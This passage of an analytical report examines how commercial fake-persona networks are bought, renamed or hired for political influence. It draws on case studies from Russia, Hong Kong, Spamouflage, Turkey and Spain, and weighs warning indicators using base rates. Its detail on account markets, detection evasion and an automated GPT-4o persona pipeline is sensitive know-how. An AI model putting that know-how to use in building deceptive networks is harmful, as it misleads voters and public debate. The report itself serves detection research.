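# Warning signs that commercial fake-persona networks are turning to political influence

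## What persona networks are and how they turn political

A persona network is a set of social media accounts, controlled by one operator, that present invented people. Each account is a synthetic persona with a made-up name and biography, and often an AI-generated face or voice. Many of these networks are ordinary, if dishonest, businesses whose operators sell T-shirts and subscriptions, collect advertising money, look for sales leads, or rent the accounts to people who want to inflate their like counts. Some later carry political messages, and in several documented cases an advocacy group or a government was behind the change.

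An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to shape public debate for a strategic goal. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, calls such an effort coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) when fake accounts are central to it, and its current policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, keeps that wording. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) distinguished CIB from everyday inauthentic behaviour, which mostly aims to get content seen by more people, often for financial reasons. A financially motivated operation (FMO) is a deceptive network that aims to make money, even when it posts about politics. Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* that Meta discloses its CIB removals but often does not disclose its other removals. The public record is therefore fuller for networks with political aims than for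 those that only sought money.

### How a persona network earns money

The operator first needs accounts, preferably old ones, because platforms police new accounts most closely. Lala, in *The Hidden Economy of Spam*, recorded prices in 2022 after joining one of the largest communities of Facebook spammers in South Asia. A page thirty days old cost about six cents, and a personal account from 2009 cost about $2.11. American accounts cost roughly 40% more. An operator short of cash could rent a group of a million members by the month. The operator then attracts an audience with recycled memes and stolen videos, and posts the same link from several accounts to make it look popular and hide who is behind it.

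Advertising is the steadiest source of income. Facebook then required 600,000 minutes of watch time before a page could run ads in its videos, but vendors sold watch time, and one offered to unlock a page for $30. Meta also paid bonuses for short videos, between $1,200 and $35,000 a month per page. Pages with access to the bonus sold for about 9% of the bonus's value, which Lala interpreted as buyers' and sellers' estimate of the chance of earning the full amount.

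Personas that sell products need to reach many people, because only a small share of viewers buy. The operator attaches a shop link to a popular meme and posts it in large groups. If the shop belongs to a partner who pays a commission, this is called affiliate marketing. Some spammers already use politics to sell products; Lala found them selling "Trump Coins" to people whose loyalties made them easy customers, some of whom never received a coin. Personas can also steer people to a human salesperson. *This salesperson does not exist* (2022) documented 1,003 fake LinkedIn accounts with AI-generated faces that were used to find sales leads, and noted that the tactics matched those of covert propaganda campaigns.

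Other operators sell the accounts' activity. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), researchers at a NATO-accredited centre in Riga bought fake likes, comments, shares and views for 126 of their own posts in late 2025. Some 30,000 fake accounts delivered about 100,000 of these. Ten euros could buy 156,000 views on X. The sellers' income is harder to trace because most payments go into pooled cryptocurrency wallets, but one address of a Russia-based provider received about $265,000 over 26 months. Such bots still mostly promote cryptocurrency scams and commercial material, but the researchers have seen the political share grow each year.

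The accounts themselves are also for sale. Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 38,253 accounts listed on 11 open marketplaces between February and June 2024, at a median price of $157. Humour and memes formed the largest category. The asking prices totalled more than $64 million, but that overstates the size of the trade. Accounts may not sell for their asking price, and 345 listings above $20,000 made up $38 million of the total. One seller described an Instagram account as "fresh and ready for whatever purposes you need". The seller meant product promotion, but nothing in such a sale limits the buyer to that use.

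### What generative AI has made cheaper

In 2020 the investigator Ben Nimmo, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, found a set of automated Twitter accounts that filled their profiles with broken sentences from Bram Stoker's *Dracula* (Nimmo, 2020, *Dracula's Botnet*). The text might have fooled a spam filter but was unlikely to fool a reader. Convincing text required a person who knew the language. A convincing face required a stolen photograph or, by then, an image generator, which could produce a portrait but not pictures of the same person's everyday life.

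Both limits have largely gone. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a pipeline that ran without human input after setup. A spreadsheet held the instructions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, an image service drew the same invented character each time, and a scheduling tool published the results on every platform in the test. Ten euros paid for hundreds of short videos or thousands of images. Operators can also place the character beside real politicians at real events. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026), Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness made this point about an AI-generated soldier with a million Instagram followers, whose account sent admirers to a paid subscription site. Newer fake accounts also post better text, with comments in several languages that fit the tone of the post above them, and they reach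 people through a journalist's or influencer's audience.

Some costs have not fallen in the same way. Most platforms ask for a phone number, and the price of a text-message verification depends on what SIM cards cost and how strictly a country regulates them. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* put the average at $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. Fake accounts also cost more in 2025 than in 2024 on the platforms that the Riga researchers could compare. Followers still take time or money to acquire, so a newcomer with the best image generator still lacks an audience. This is probably why old commercial accounts keep their value for political buyers. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats it as unsettled whether better and more plentiful content changes anyone's mind.

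### The routes into politics

A persona network can turn political when its operator takes a political client, with no change to the accounts' ownership. In 2020 the US marketing firm Rally Forge ran fake profiles on behalf of the nonprofit Turning Point USA. An automated network may need to change even less. Perhaps two-thirds of the Dracula accounts that Nimmo viewed had posted only scraps of the novel or unrelated material in languages such as Korean and French. Others boosted Spamouflage, a pro-China political spam network. Nimmo concluded that the accounts were most likely for hire to any customer.

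The operator can instead sell the accounts, along with their followers, to someone else. Such a sale is one form of ownership transfer, which also includes rental and theft. Lala, writing with platforms in mind, argued that a change of owner is suspicious in itself when a page or group has already reached a huge audience.

Networks also get accounts from thieves. FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, described a Spamouflage network of 450 Facebook pages and profiles whose operators used hacked accounts alongside invented personas. Stolen accounts are hard to distinguish from bought ones, since thieves sell what they steal. One Twitter account that Nimmo traced, "Christian", belonged to an English-speaking user until May 2017 and reappeared in July 2020 posting for Spamouflage, apparently after being hacked. The three-year gap is an example of dormancy, a long silence before an account becomes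 active again.

In the last route, operators turn to politics because they find it earns more, without a buyer, thief or client being involved. For *The Macedonian Fake News Industry and the 2016 US Election*, Hughes and Waismel-Manor interviewed makers of false news in Veles, a poor town in what is now North Macedonia, and paid to take the online course that had trained many of them. Its teacher, Mirko Ceselkoski, told the researchers that some students had begun with health and celebrity pages and moved to politics when they saw higher engagement and profit. They tried advertisements against both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton and found that the ones against Clinton spread further and earned more. Three operators reported about €1,000 a month in extra income, in a town where the average monthly wage was $380.

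Ten years later a medical student in India, whom KQED's *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* calls Sam, went through much the same process with AI. Sam first tried to create an Indian model, then switched to an American one because Americans tip more. This was an audience pivot, a change in whom a persona or network addresses. The first private messages came from older Trump supporters, so Sam gave the model a red cap and strong views on deportation. This was content retooling, a change in what the accounts post. A liberal version failed. Sam believed none of the opinions and spent thirty minutes to an hour a day on the work.

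### The same posts from a different cause

A follower of any of these accounts would see much the same change, with a familiar face that used to post one kind of material now posting politics. An outside researcher can also see details such as dates, languages and shared links, but rarely the payment or the instruction behind the posts. Philip Howard of Oxford, quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Pizza, politics and pure fiction* (2017), thought it impossible to tell ideological fake news sites from cash-driven ones on Facebook. The amount of political content does not reveal the motive either. Among the 49 networks that Appel and colleagues studied, politics and social issues were the most frequent topics on Facebook for both money-seeking and influence-seeking networks. Even after a long investigation, Reset Tech could not identify who ran the large network of fake Facebook pages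 described in *Under the Radar*. The pages ran both commercial and political advertisements, and half of them had posted in Russian.

A network that turns to politics only because it pays better differs from one that a client hires or a buyer takes over for political ends. The client or buyer can keep the messages going at a loss. An operator following profit has the same purpose as before, picks topics and even candidates by click rates, and will presumably go back to diabetes tips or dog breeds when those pay better again. In this report, "conversion" therefore means only a change to political messaging for a client, a state or the operator's own political aims. Counting every profitable turn to politics as a conversion would lengthen the list of past cases, and a warning system based on that list would mostly catch clickbait.

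Commercial and political networks are not always easy to tell apart. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the biggest risk with accounts like the AI soldier is that someone will turn them into a "bot army" for propaganda. Nothing in the reporting shows that this has happened to that account. But a political client might want to rent an audience of Trump supporters that an operator gathered for money, so political content posted for profit could precede a conversion to political influence. Motives can also remain in dispute long afterwards. Hughes and Waismel-Manor found economic motives in Veles, while an earlier journalistic investigation traced some of the sites to a local lawyer who had help from two American conservative writers and a Russian nationalist.

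Three outcomes therefore need separate names, whatever the accounts look like:

- **Profit:** the operator posts politics because it brings clicks, sales or subscriptions.
- **Client:** a campaign, company or advocacy group pays for the messages. An operator with a cause of their own belongs here too, as their own client.
- **State:** a government or its agents direct the messages, through their own staff or through a contractor.

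A network's route into politics does not determine whether it ends up serving profit or a state. In 2020, a group from Kosovo used a stolen comedy page to post pro-Republican-style clickbait, apparently for profit. A commercial firm can also work for a state. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described accounts that likely belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial-level government clients and aiming mainly at American audiences. The distinction also matters to readers. One of the researchers behind the study of the 49 networks suggested, in an article from Stanford University (2026), that users might treat such content differently if they recognised its motive as commercial.

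### Indicators, lead times and odds

A precursor is something observable that came before a conversion in a known case. Precursors are easy to find because people usually look for them in hindsight. An indicator is a precursor that someone has defined in advance, with a threshold, and then watches for. For example, an odd-looking sky before a storm is a precursor, while a barometer falling by more than a set amount in three hours is an indicator. Intelligence services have long built warning systems on lists of indicators.

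Lead time is the interval between the first visible indicator and the event it warns of. If the barometer drops at noon and the rain starts at four, the lead time is four hours. Even an accurate indicator has no lead time if it appears only when the political posts do.

The base rate is how often the event happens in the whole population, before anyone looks at an indicator. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, the base rate of rain is 10%.

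The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the indicator appears before the event than when no event follows. Suppose the barometer drops before eight in ten rainy days and two in ten dry ones. The ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4.

A forecast needs both of the last two numbers. Of every hundred days in the town, ten are wet and ninety are dry, with a drop on eight of the wet days and eighteen of the dry ones. It therefore rains on 8 of the 26 days with a drop, or about 31%. The same instrument predicts a rarer event much less reliably. If only one persona network in a thousand ever turned political (an invented figure), an indicator with a ratio of 4 would raise the probability for a network that showed it from 0.1% to about 0.4%. To estimate the ratio for a real indicator, a researcher also has to know how often it appears in networks that never turned political, and investigators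 seldom write reports about those.

A few possible indicators already exist. Nimmo suggested that commercial amplifier accounts can expose an influence operation when they suddenly turn to geopolitical themes. The Cambridge team found that prices for verifying fake accounts rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections, but found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. This measure picks up demand for new accounts in a country, but it cannot identify the buyers and would miss an operator who turned an old commercial network to politics without buying anything.

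In the recorded cases, what signs could observers see before a network turned political, and how long before? And are those signs common enough in such networks, compared with networks that never turn political, for someone to use them to forecast election interference?

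## Spam accounts bought in bulk: Russia in 2011 and Hong Kong in 2019

Russia held a parliamentary election on 4 December 2011, and protests against the official result began in Moscow the next day. Supporters and opponents of the Kremlin argued on Twitter under shared hashtags, which thousands of automated accounts soon filled with gibberish and partisan jeers. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* (2012), Thomas, Grier and Paxson traced these accounts to the spam trade. They had each account's email address, registration date and login IP addresses, which outsiders rarely see.

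### A flood from a stock of nearly a million accounts

The attackers used a method the three researchers call message dilution. Anyone can post under a hashtag, so an attacker who posts enough nonsense can bury what real people write there. Starting from the hashtag for Triumfalnaya Square, the site of one protest, the researchers found twenty hashtags under attack on 5 and 6 December. Of the 46,846 accounts that used them, 25,860 were bots. The bots sent 440,793 tweets in the two days, about a third of all tweets from the 46,846 accounts. At the peak they sent 1,846 a minute.

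Of the bots, 99.5% had registered with mail.ru, a Russian email provider, and their names and addresses followed four patterns that did not occur among genuine mail.ru users. The researchers kept the patterns secret and applied them to every Twitter account registered with a mail.ru address in the previous year. They found 975,283 matching accounts, with an error rate of about 4% in a sample checked by hand. Twitter had suspended only a fifth of these. The attack used about 3% of the accounts, which had been registered in bursts, mostly one pattern at a time. This is what one would expect from a shop that makes accounts in bulk and sells them to anyone, and the researchers concluded that the attackers had probably bought from one, though they had no record of a sale.

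The accounts' friendships also suggest a change of owner. Four-fifths of the stock had no tweets, followers or friends, although the accounts had existed for months. The attack accounts had friends, mostly one another, and the median attack account followed 121 accounts and had 122 followers. If the accounts' maker had built these links, the rest of the stock would presumably have had them too. The buyers probably added them, perhaps hoping that connected accounts would escape suspension or rank higher in searches.

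Only 1% of the bots' logins came from Russia, compared with 56% for the genuine users in the same conversations. About 39% of the bots' internet addresses appeared on a blacklist of machines that send spam or spread malware, which suggests that the attackers worked through hacked home computers. The blacklist is an imprecise indicator, though, since it also contained 21% of the genuine users' addresses.

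The flood began about a day after the vote. Most of the bots that already existed had posted nothing in November, and on the evening of 5 December they started in a single burst. Preparation had begun by May 2011, when 4,215 of the accounts posted for the first time, attacking a prominent anti-corruption blogger. By December the network had sent nearly 1.8 million tweets in scattered bursts, with thousands of accounts at a time posting one-sided political opinions mixed with unrelated headlines. Hardly anyone is likely to have seen the early tweets, because the accounts had no genuine followers and used no hashtags.

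Twitter could therefore have had seven months' warning of the attack, but only from the political posts of May 2011, when the turn to politics had already happened. The accounts that posted then had no history of advertising, and the first thing that thousands of them ever posted was political. Idleness was not a useful sign, because such a shop keeps idle accounts in stock. An analyst who marked the whole stock as future political accounts would have been wrong about roughly 97 in every 100, at least for this attack.

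Thomas and colleagues also noticed that the messages stayed much the same for months. They took this to mean that one party controlled the accounts throughout, since competing renters would have posted different kinds of spam. Profit is therefore an unlikely motive for the flood. The researchers could not tell whether a state or a private client was behind it.

### Resale notices and old languages in the Hong Kong archive

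On 19 August 2019, Twitter publicly released the posts of 936 accounts that it had removed, and attributed them to a Chinese state-backed operation against the protests in Hong Kong. The protests had started over a bill to allow extradition to mainland China. The archive held 3.6 million tweets, the oldest from December 2007. Uren, Thomas and Wallis (2019) analysed it in *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. They could not check Twitter's attribution and assumed it was correct. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council in Washington, published a separate analysis, *Twitter's Hong Kong Archives*.

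Only about 1,600 of the tweets, roughly one in 2,250, concerned the Hong Kong protests, and they came from 112 accounts. Much of the rest was spam. The accounts had tweeted in Indonesian, Arabic, English, Korean, Japanese and Russian, about British football, Korean boy bands and pornography. Most of the 2017 tweets were in Indonesian, and a large share of the Indonesian material promoted a telecom company. Chinese became more common after mid-2017. The accounts with the most retweets had been posting in other languages since 2011, and according to DFRLab they began posting in Chinese only in late 2018. The profile locations often did not match the languages of the posts. Uren and colleagues attribute this to the accounts' earlier use in marketing, since spammers like to claim an address in a rich country where the customers live.

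Some accounts were used to advertise their own sale. On 2 October 2016 someone used @SamanthxBerg to announce, in Indonesian, an auction of the account and its 14,000 followers. Four days later the account posted, "i just become the new owner, wanna be my friend?" The archive contains more than 630 tweets with phrases such as "test new owner", "new own" or simply "test". These tweets are direct evidence that accounts changed hands, and an outsider could have found them at the time by searching.

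Resale notices have weaknesses as an indicator. The main one is that a notice shows only that an account is on the market, and most accounts on the market are probably bought to sell things. The buyer of @SamanthxBerg in October 2016, for example, may have been another spammer who later resold it. A tweet that says only "test" can come from anyone trying out software. Uren and colleagues counted tweets, not accounts, so the share of accounts with a resale notice is unknown. The archive also can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, because it contains only accounts that Twitter had already tied to the operation.

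DFRLab also looked at when the accounts were created. Almost a quarter of the archive dates from just two days, with 97 accounts created on 16 August 2017 and 119 on 30 August. Older accounts resumed posting after long silences. @Licuwangxiaoyua, created in July 2009, posted promotions in English into 2010, then nothing until 2019, when it began attacking the Hong Kong opposition. Its silence gave no useful lead time, because nobody can tell a dormant account that will be sold from one its owner has abandoned, and this one was already posting about politics when it resumed.

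It is less clear that the operators bought all of the accounts. DFRLab thought that many of them may have belonged to a "retweet farm", a business that retweets whatever customers pay for. The accounts relied heavily on the same automation tool, and some promoted commercial links alongside politics. One, listed in the archive only as "Joe", mixed Arabic and Indonesian advertising with Chinese posts about the United States and the extradition bill. An operator who had bought "Joe" would have had little reason to keep advertising, except perhaps as cover. When a retweet farm changes customers, its accounts keep the same owner, so there would be no resale notices or gap in posting. The archive may well contain both bought and hired accounts. If Twitter's attribution is right, the accounts posted political content for a state whether they were bought or hired.

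### The earlier campaign against Guo Wengui

The network had been posting political attacks for two years before the Hong Kong protests. Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman who had fled to the United States, was publicly accusing senior officials in Beijing of corruption. In April 2017 Interpol issued a notice for his arrest at China's request. Five days later, on 24 April, accounts in the archive began to attack him. By the end of July 2019, 618 accounts had sent at least 38,732 tweets against him, about 24 times as many as the network posted about Hong Kong. The early posts followed the working week, except for an unexplained gap on Wednesdays. One account posted the same text 41 times over seven months, always at 12 or 42 minutes past the hour. As the Hong Kong protests grew, some accounts attacked both Guo and the protesters.

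The growth of Chinese-language posts after mid-2017 came two years before the Hong Kong campaign, and the batches of August 2017 came twenty months before it. Neither could have warned of the campaign against Guo, because many of the Chinese posts were part of it and the batches appeared four months after it began. Only the resale notice of October 2016 came before all the political activity in the archive, and it counts as a warning only if that sale was connected to the Chinese operators.

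Uren and colleagues thought that the operators had bought old accounts with followers as a shortcut, because events in Hong Kong moved too fast for them to build credible personas. They contrast this with Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American personas before the 2016 US election and cultivated some of them for years. Haste can be only part of the explanation, because by June 2019 the operators had been running this network for over two years and had still not built an audience for it. The researchers also suggest that the work may have gone to a contractor, or that Chinese officials may have had little experience of platforms they do not control.

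### Events that set the accounts off

The operators could react quickly to news that embarrassed Beijing. ASPI's researchers found several smaller campaigns in the same archive, each tied to such a story. The table compares them with the 2011 Russian campaign. Thomas and colleagues counted the Russian accounts, and Uren and colleagues counted the Chinese ones.

| Event | First posts | Accounts | Tweets |
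|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed Russian election, 4 December 2011 | 1 day later | 25,860 | 440,793 |
| Interpol notice for Guo Wengui, April 2017 | 5 days later | 618 | at least 38,732 |
| Arrest of Yu Wensheng, a human rights lawyer, 19 January 2018 | 4 days later | 80 | about 218 |
| News that police had taken Gui Minhai, a bookseller, off a train, 23 January 2018 | same day | 193 | at least 350 |
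| Announcement that police had arrested ten army veterans over a protest, 9 December 2018 | same day | not given | 683 |

The campaign against the veterans began at 8:43 a.m. Beijing time, with a new tweet every few minutes until mid-afternoon. The accounts that attacked Gui were mostly "clean", meaning someone had created them for that campaign, so old adverts, resale notices and changes of language would have given no warning of it.

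The Hong Kong campaign built up more slowly. The first relevant tweet in the archive, about the planned extradition bill, was posted on 14 April 2019 by @HKpoliticalnew, an account whose profile professed love for Hong Kong and for China. A few more followed every few days through April and May. The first large spike came on 14 June, during the mass protests, and another came on 1 July, when protesters stormed the legislature. English-language tweets also began on 1 July, presumably because foreign interest had grown. Anyone who had already listed the accounts because of the campaign against Guo would have had two months' warning before the first spike. Twitter made its announcement 127 days after the first tweet.

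Crises seem to determine when such a network becomes active and on what subject. But a crisis alone is a poor warning sign, because arrests and protests happen every day and researchers found these campaigns by starting with the fake accounts and then looking for a cause. Analysts cannot predict arrests, but election dates are public long in advance.

### Spamouflage since 2019

Twitter's removals did not stop the operators. Besides the 936 accounts, the company had suspended about 200,000 more before they became very active, many of them created after its first suspensions. *Twitter data shows China using fake accounts to spread propaganda* (The Strategist, June 2020) reported ASPI's findings on a new set of almost 24,000 accounts with only 350,000 tweets. The set averaged about 15 tweets per account, compared with nearly 4,000 in the 2019 archive, which left far fewer old tweets to search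 for signs of an earlier owner. The researchers thought the operators were probably trying to use the underground market in stolen accounts. The accounts posted from eight to five, Monday to Friday, Beijing time, and the operators had begun to include the protests and unrest in the United States in their messages.

Some of the Dracula accounts boosted Spamouflage, a wider operation that Graphika named in September 2019. Google tracks it as Dragonbridge and reported disrupting more than 50,000 instances of its activity in 2022. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages and, according to Rosen's *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, linked the scattered clusters as one operation for the first time. Meta also found links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

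After Ben Nimmo moved from Graphika to Meta, he, Torrey and colleagues concluded in *Adversarial Threat Report* (2023) that the operators had probably acquired the Pages, followers included, from spam businesses. About 560,000 accounts followed the Pages, primarily from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, none of which the operation was trying to reach. Some Pages had earlier run adverts for phone cases, clothing or children's accessories. One had posted lingerie adverts in Chinese and then switched abruptly to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan. Such a sudden change of product, language and audience was obvious, but it came too late to serve as a warning. The followers were an earlier sign. A shop with Chinese adverts and a Bangladeshi following has almost certainly bought its followers, and an investigator could see that before any political posts appeared. But plenty of shops buy followers,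 so this is a sign of fraud more than of politics.

From 2023 some of the operators tried a more careful approach. *Pro-CCP Spamouflage campaign experiments with new tactics targeting the US* (Thomas, 2024) describes four X accounts that posed as supporters of Donald Trump. Elise Thomas, one of the ASPI researchers of 2019, had by then moved to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. One of the accounts, @WubbaLubbaDub18, had smeared Hong Kong's protesters in Mandarin since 2020. It went silent in April 2022, returned in English in May 2023, and was soon talking to real Trump supporters. Another, @GailS5z, posted mostly in Mandarin until 16 April 2023 and returned in English on 8 May. A fifth account, which Thomas grouped with these, had apparently belonged to a genuine Greek user until April 2021, when it changed from Greek to Mandarin overnight. A year later it switched to English.

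The four pro-Trump accounts already worked for the operation before they changed audience, so they were not commercial accounts turning political. Two of them followed a sequence similar to the older cases, going silent and then returning in a new language. The change came in the spring of 2023, which gave about eighteen months of warning before the US presidential election.

Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) added fifteen more X accounts and one TikTok account, all posing as Americans or as campaigners on American issues. One X account had used the branding of a Korean-language pro-China outlet. In late 2023 it switched to English, renamed itself "Common fireman" and added American flags. Another persona was a New York veteran, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, then a 31-year-old influencer in Florida, all within fifteen months. In that time its operators deleted a cartoon that linked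 it to Spamouflage. The operators also seem to have understood that investigators look for gaps in posting. When one supposed anti-war activist resumed posting in June 2023 after three weeks of silence, the account blamed a relapse of depression.

The operation was still active in 2026. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) described 90 Facebook and 13 Instagram profiles that spread AI-generated images before Tibetans in exile voted on 26 April. Some of the Facebook profiles had taken part in a campaign against the same Tibetan leader in July 2022. The network had also focused on Taiwan's 2024 elections, fentanyl in the United States and Japan's prime minister. Anyone who had kept a list of the 2022 profiles would have known almost four years ahead that somebody held accounts for use against that community, but not when they would use them.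 In July, Fulde-Hardy's *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (2026) reported a new tactic, doctored flyers meant to disrupt events critical of China.

Just before the US midterm elections, Graphika's *The #Americans* (2026) identified three sets of accounts on X. In the first, a likely successor to an account that Graphika had already linked to Spamouflage had been posting divisive American content since June 2025. It was an old account with unrelated posts from more than a decade earlier. In the second, four accounts previously tied to Spamouflage were boosting a conservative persona. The third centred on an account about Philippine culture with more than 200,000 followers, which had been silent from 2022 to 2024 and was now posting pro-China and divisive American material. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) noted that Graphika could not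 establish whether this account had been hijacked or sold. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied any interference in US elections.

In August 2026 X also announced that it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which had posted on American AI and energy policy. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta thinks they may overlap with the Chinese contractor's accounts that OpenAI had described in June, and complains that X did not explain what the other 199,800 were doing. That omission also matters for forecasting, because the share of accounts used for politics is about one in a thousand if most of the others were idle, but far higher if they were posting on other political topics.

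### Why bought accounts drew so little attention

DiResta reports that six covert networks sent 705,864 tweets during the 2022 US midterms, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Twitter had linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. Most investigators of Spamouflage report similarly low engagement. DFRLab found one post about the Tibetan election that the network had shared more than 300 times but that no real person appeared to have interacted with.

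Part of the explanation is that followers do not take an interest when an account changes subject. When Uren and colleagues mapped who retweeted whom in June 2019, several of the central accounts were promoting the sex industry. Any real followers of those accounts had no reason to care about extradition law. The followers of Meta's 954 Pages were even less useful, since most probably came from engagement farms, which sell clicks from fake or paid accounts. Buying followers makes a profile look good but gives the buyer very little else.

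The operators also took little trouble. According to Nimmo and colleagues, they often began using the Pages without changing them. They put Chinese headlines on English articles and misspelled the names of the people they were attacking. In September 2022 they were still announcing Nancy Pelosi's forthcoming visit to Taiwan, a month after it had taken place. Hundreds of accounts posted the same supposedly personal comment, sometimes with a serial number attached. The staff worked in shifts, with breaks for lunch and supper, and may simply have been filling a quota, in which case their pay did not depend on whether anyone replied.

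The few successes support this explanation, because their operators built the audiences that buying accounts was supposed to provide. When @WubbaLubbaDub18 returned in May 2023, its posts at first drew no response. It then began replying to real Trump supporters, and by the end of the month its posts were getting dozens of reactions. Two of its posts that September, presenting a new Huawei phone as a failure of the Biden administration, reached 16,000 and 20,000 views. @ktwsports, another of the four, used "follow trains", in which strangers agree to follow one another. The conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones shared one of its posts in February 2024, and more than 416,000 people saw it. The Harlan Report, the persona that had begun as a New York veteran, got 1.5 million views on one TikTok video mocking Joe Biden. None of these accounts relied on followers gained through earlier commercial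 use. The Philippine culture account comes closest to testing whether a ready-made audience helps, and most of the engagement that Graphika saw there still came from inside the network. Old accounts may be worth more to political buyers for their age than for their followers.

Likes and shares are the wrong measure, however, when the aim is to drown out a conversation, which the bots of 2011 could do by volume alone. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who has tracked Spamouflage for years, told the Associated Press that it had no chance of tipping a real political debate but had done better at suppressing information, often by harassing members of the Chinese diaspora. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese government floods the site's search results with pornography whenever there is unrest, using a pool of five to ten million accounts registered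 before X tightened its sign-up rules. Zhang (2026) quotes the remark in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist*, an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. Bier gave no evidence, and ordinary sellers of pornography would produce much the same flood.

Ranking search results makes this kind of attack less effective. During the two days in 2011, Twitter users ran about 233,000 searches that listed the newest tweets first, where the bots did best. They ran another 1.1 million with the default setting, which favoured popular tweets and people close to the searcher. Thomas and colleagues counted 53% fewer bot tweets in the default results than in the newest-first results, and 64% fewer among the five most recent results, which appeared at the top of the page.

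## Accounts renamed and resold with their followers

Many Spamouflage operators took over accounts without deleting the previous owner's adverts. More careful buyers change the name and picture and delete the old posts but keep the followers, who then receive a stranger's messages.

### A romantic persona turned on election monitors

In the last days of a Turkish election campaign in 2015, supporters of President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan began promoting a Twitter account named "Oy ve Hilesi" ("Vote and Fraud"), a play on Oy ve Ötesi ("Vote and Beyond"), a civic group with more than 60,000 volunteer election observers. The account had 42,000 followers and had posted one tweet. In *How pro-government trolls are using a sexy Twitter bot*, Sozeri explains that Twitter gives each account an ID number that stays the same when the name changes. Sozeri, who volunteered for Vote and Beyond, searched for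 the number and found that only a week earlier, the account had shown a picture of an attractive young woman and posted romantic quotations from books.

The woman's audience came from an app whose users automatically follow one another, so the account also followed 41,000 people. A source told Sozeri that someone had offered the account on a webmasters' forum for 200 lira, about $70, and that the seller had traded at least 70 others. The new owner posted anonymous "testimonies" about opposition parties forcing Erdoğan's voters to change sides. Sozeri also found a pro-Erdoğan account with 182,000 followers and nine tweets, all from the last ten days of the campaign. A month earlier it had been posting popular jokes about relationships.

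The buyer of "Oy ve Hilesi" could have been a party worker, a government employee or an enthusiast willing to spend $70, so it is unclear whether the account was converted for a client or for a state. An outsider could have seen two signs beforehand. The account followed almost as many people as followed it, which suggested that it had gained followers by trading follows, and the forum advert suggested that it would soon have a new owner. Only the new name pointed to politics, and it appeared just days before the vote.

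### Spanish accounts sold in and out of politics

In Spain, someone known as "Sergarlo" used political outrage to attract followers and then sold the accounts. Miguel and Grégoire, of the research group EU DisinfoLab, discovered the sales while investigating La Verdadera Izquierda ("The True Left"), an anonymous blog that spread disinformation and earned commission on Amazon sales. Sergarlo's accounts shared the blog's posts and Amazon links. One of them, @YoEstoyConVox ("I'm with Vox"), promoted the far-right party Vox. Whoever ran both that account and the blog was probably more interested in the commission than in either side's politics.

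José Casado, a local Vox politician, bought @YoEstoyConVox and its 3,000 followers for €200 and renamed it after himself. The account had already been posting about politics for profit, so someone watching for a sudden shift to political content would have missed the sale.

@Patria_Espana went in the opposite direction, from a patriotic Twitter account to a company's. A small renewable-energy company bought it with a matching Facebook page, and told the newspaper El Diario that it had learned only later how the seller had used them. Somebody had deleted all the old tweets before the handover, but Sergarlo had set the account to tweet Amazon links automatically, and it kept doing so under the company's name, with Sergarlo's IDs in the links. Facebook's record of earlier names showed where the page came from. A new Patria_Espana account then appeared on Twitter, and its operator claimed that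 the old one had been censored. A third account that had shared Sergarlo's links ended up with a DJ.

Treating a new name and a wiped history as signs of coming propaganda would have led a monitor to exactly the wrong conclusion about @Patria_Espana. Accounts sold with their followers were also cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. Buyers could get an Instagram account with tens of thousands of followers for about €100, and bidding for one Facebook page with about 60,000 followers started at $580.

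### Facebook pages that recycled their followers

Before the European Parliament elections of May 2019, the campaign group Avaaz hired investigators to look for disinformation networks on Facebook in six countries. According to Avaaz's *Far Right Networks of Deception* (2019), they reported 550 pages and groups with about 32 million followers to Facebook, which removed 77 of them. Avaaz later raised the totals to more than 700 reported and 132 removed. Many of these pages had never changed their names, but some operators had built an audience around one subject and then renamed the page to post about another, a practice Avaaz called "recycling followers".

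In Poland, Avaaz found 53 pages with misleading name changes, and Facebook removed 27 pages with 1.9 million followers for such violations. In Italy, a football page called "Calcio Passione" became a music page and, after eight name changes, a page supporting the Five Star Movement. A page for livestock breeders in the province of Messina became a local page for the League, a right-wing party. Its operator changed the name one word at a time, and Avaaz thinks the double meaning of "league" helped the changes get past Facebook's automatic checks.

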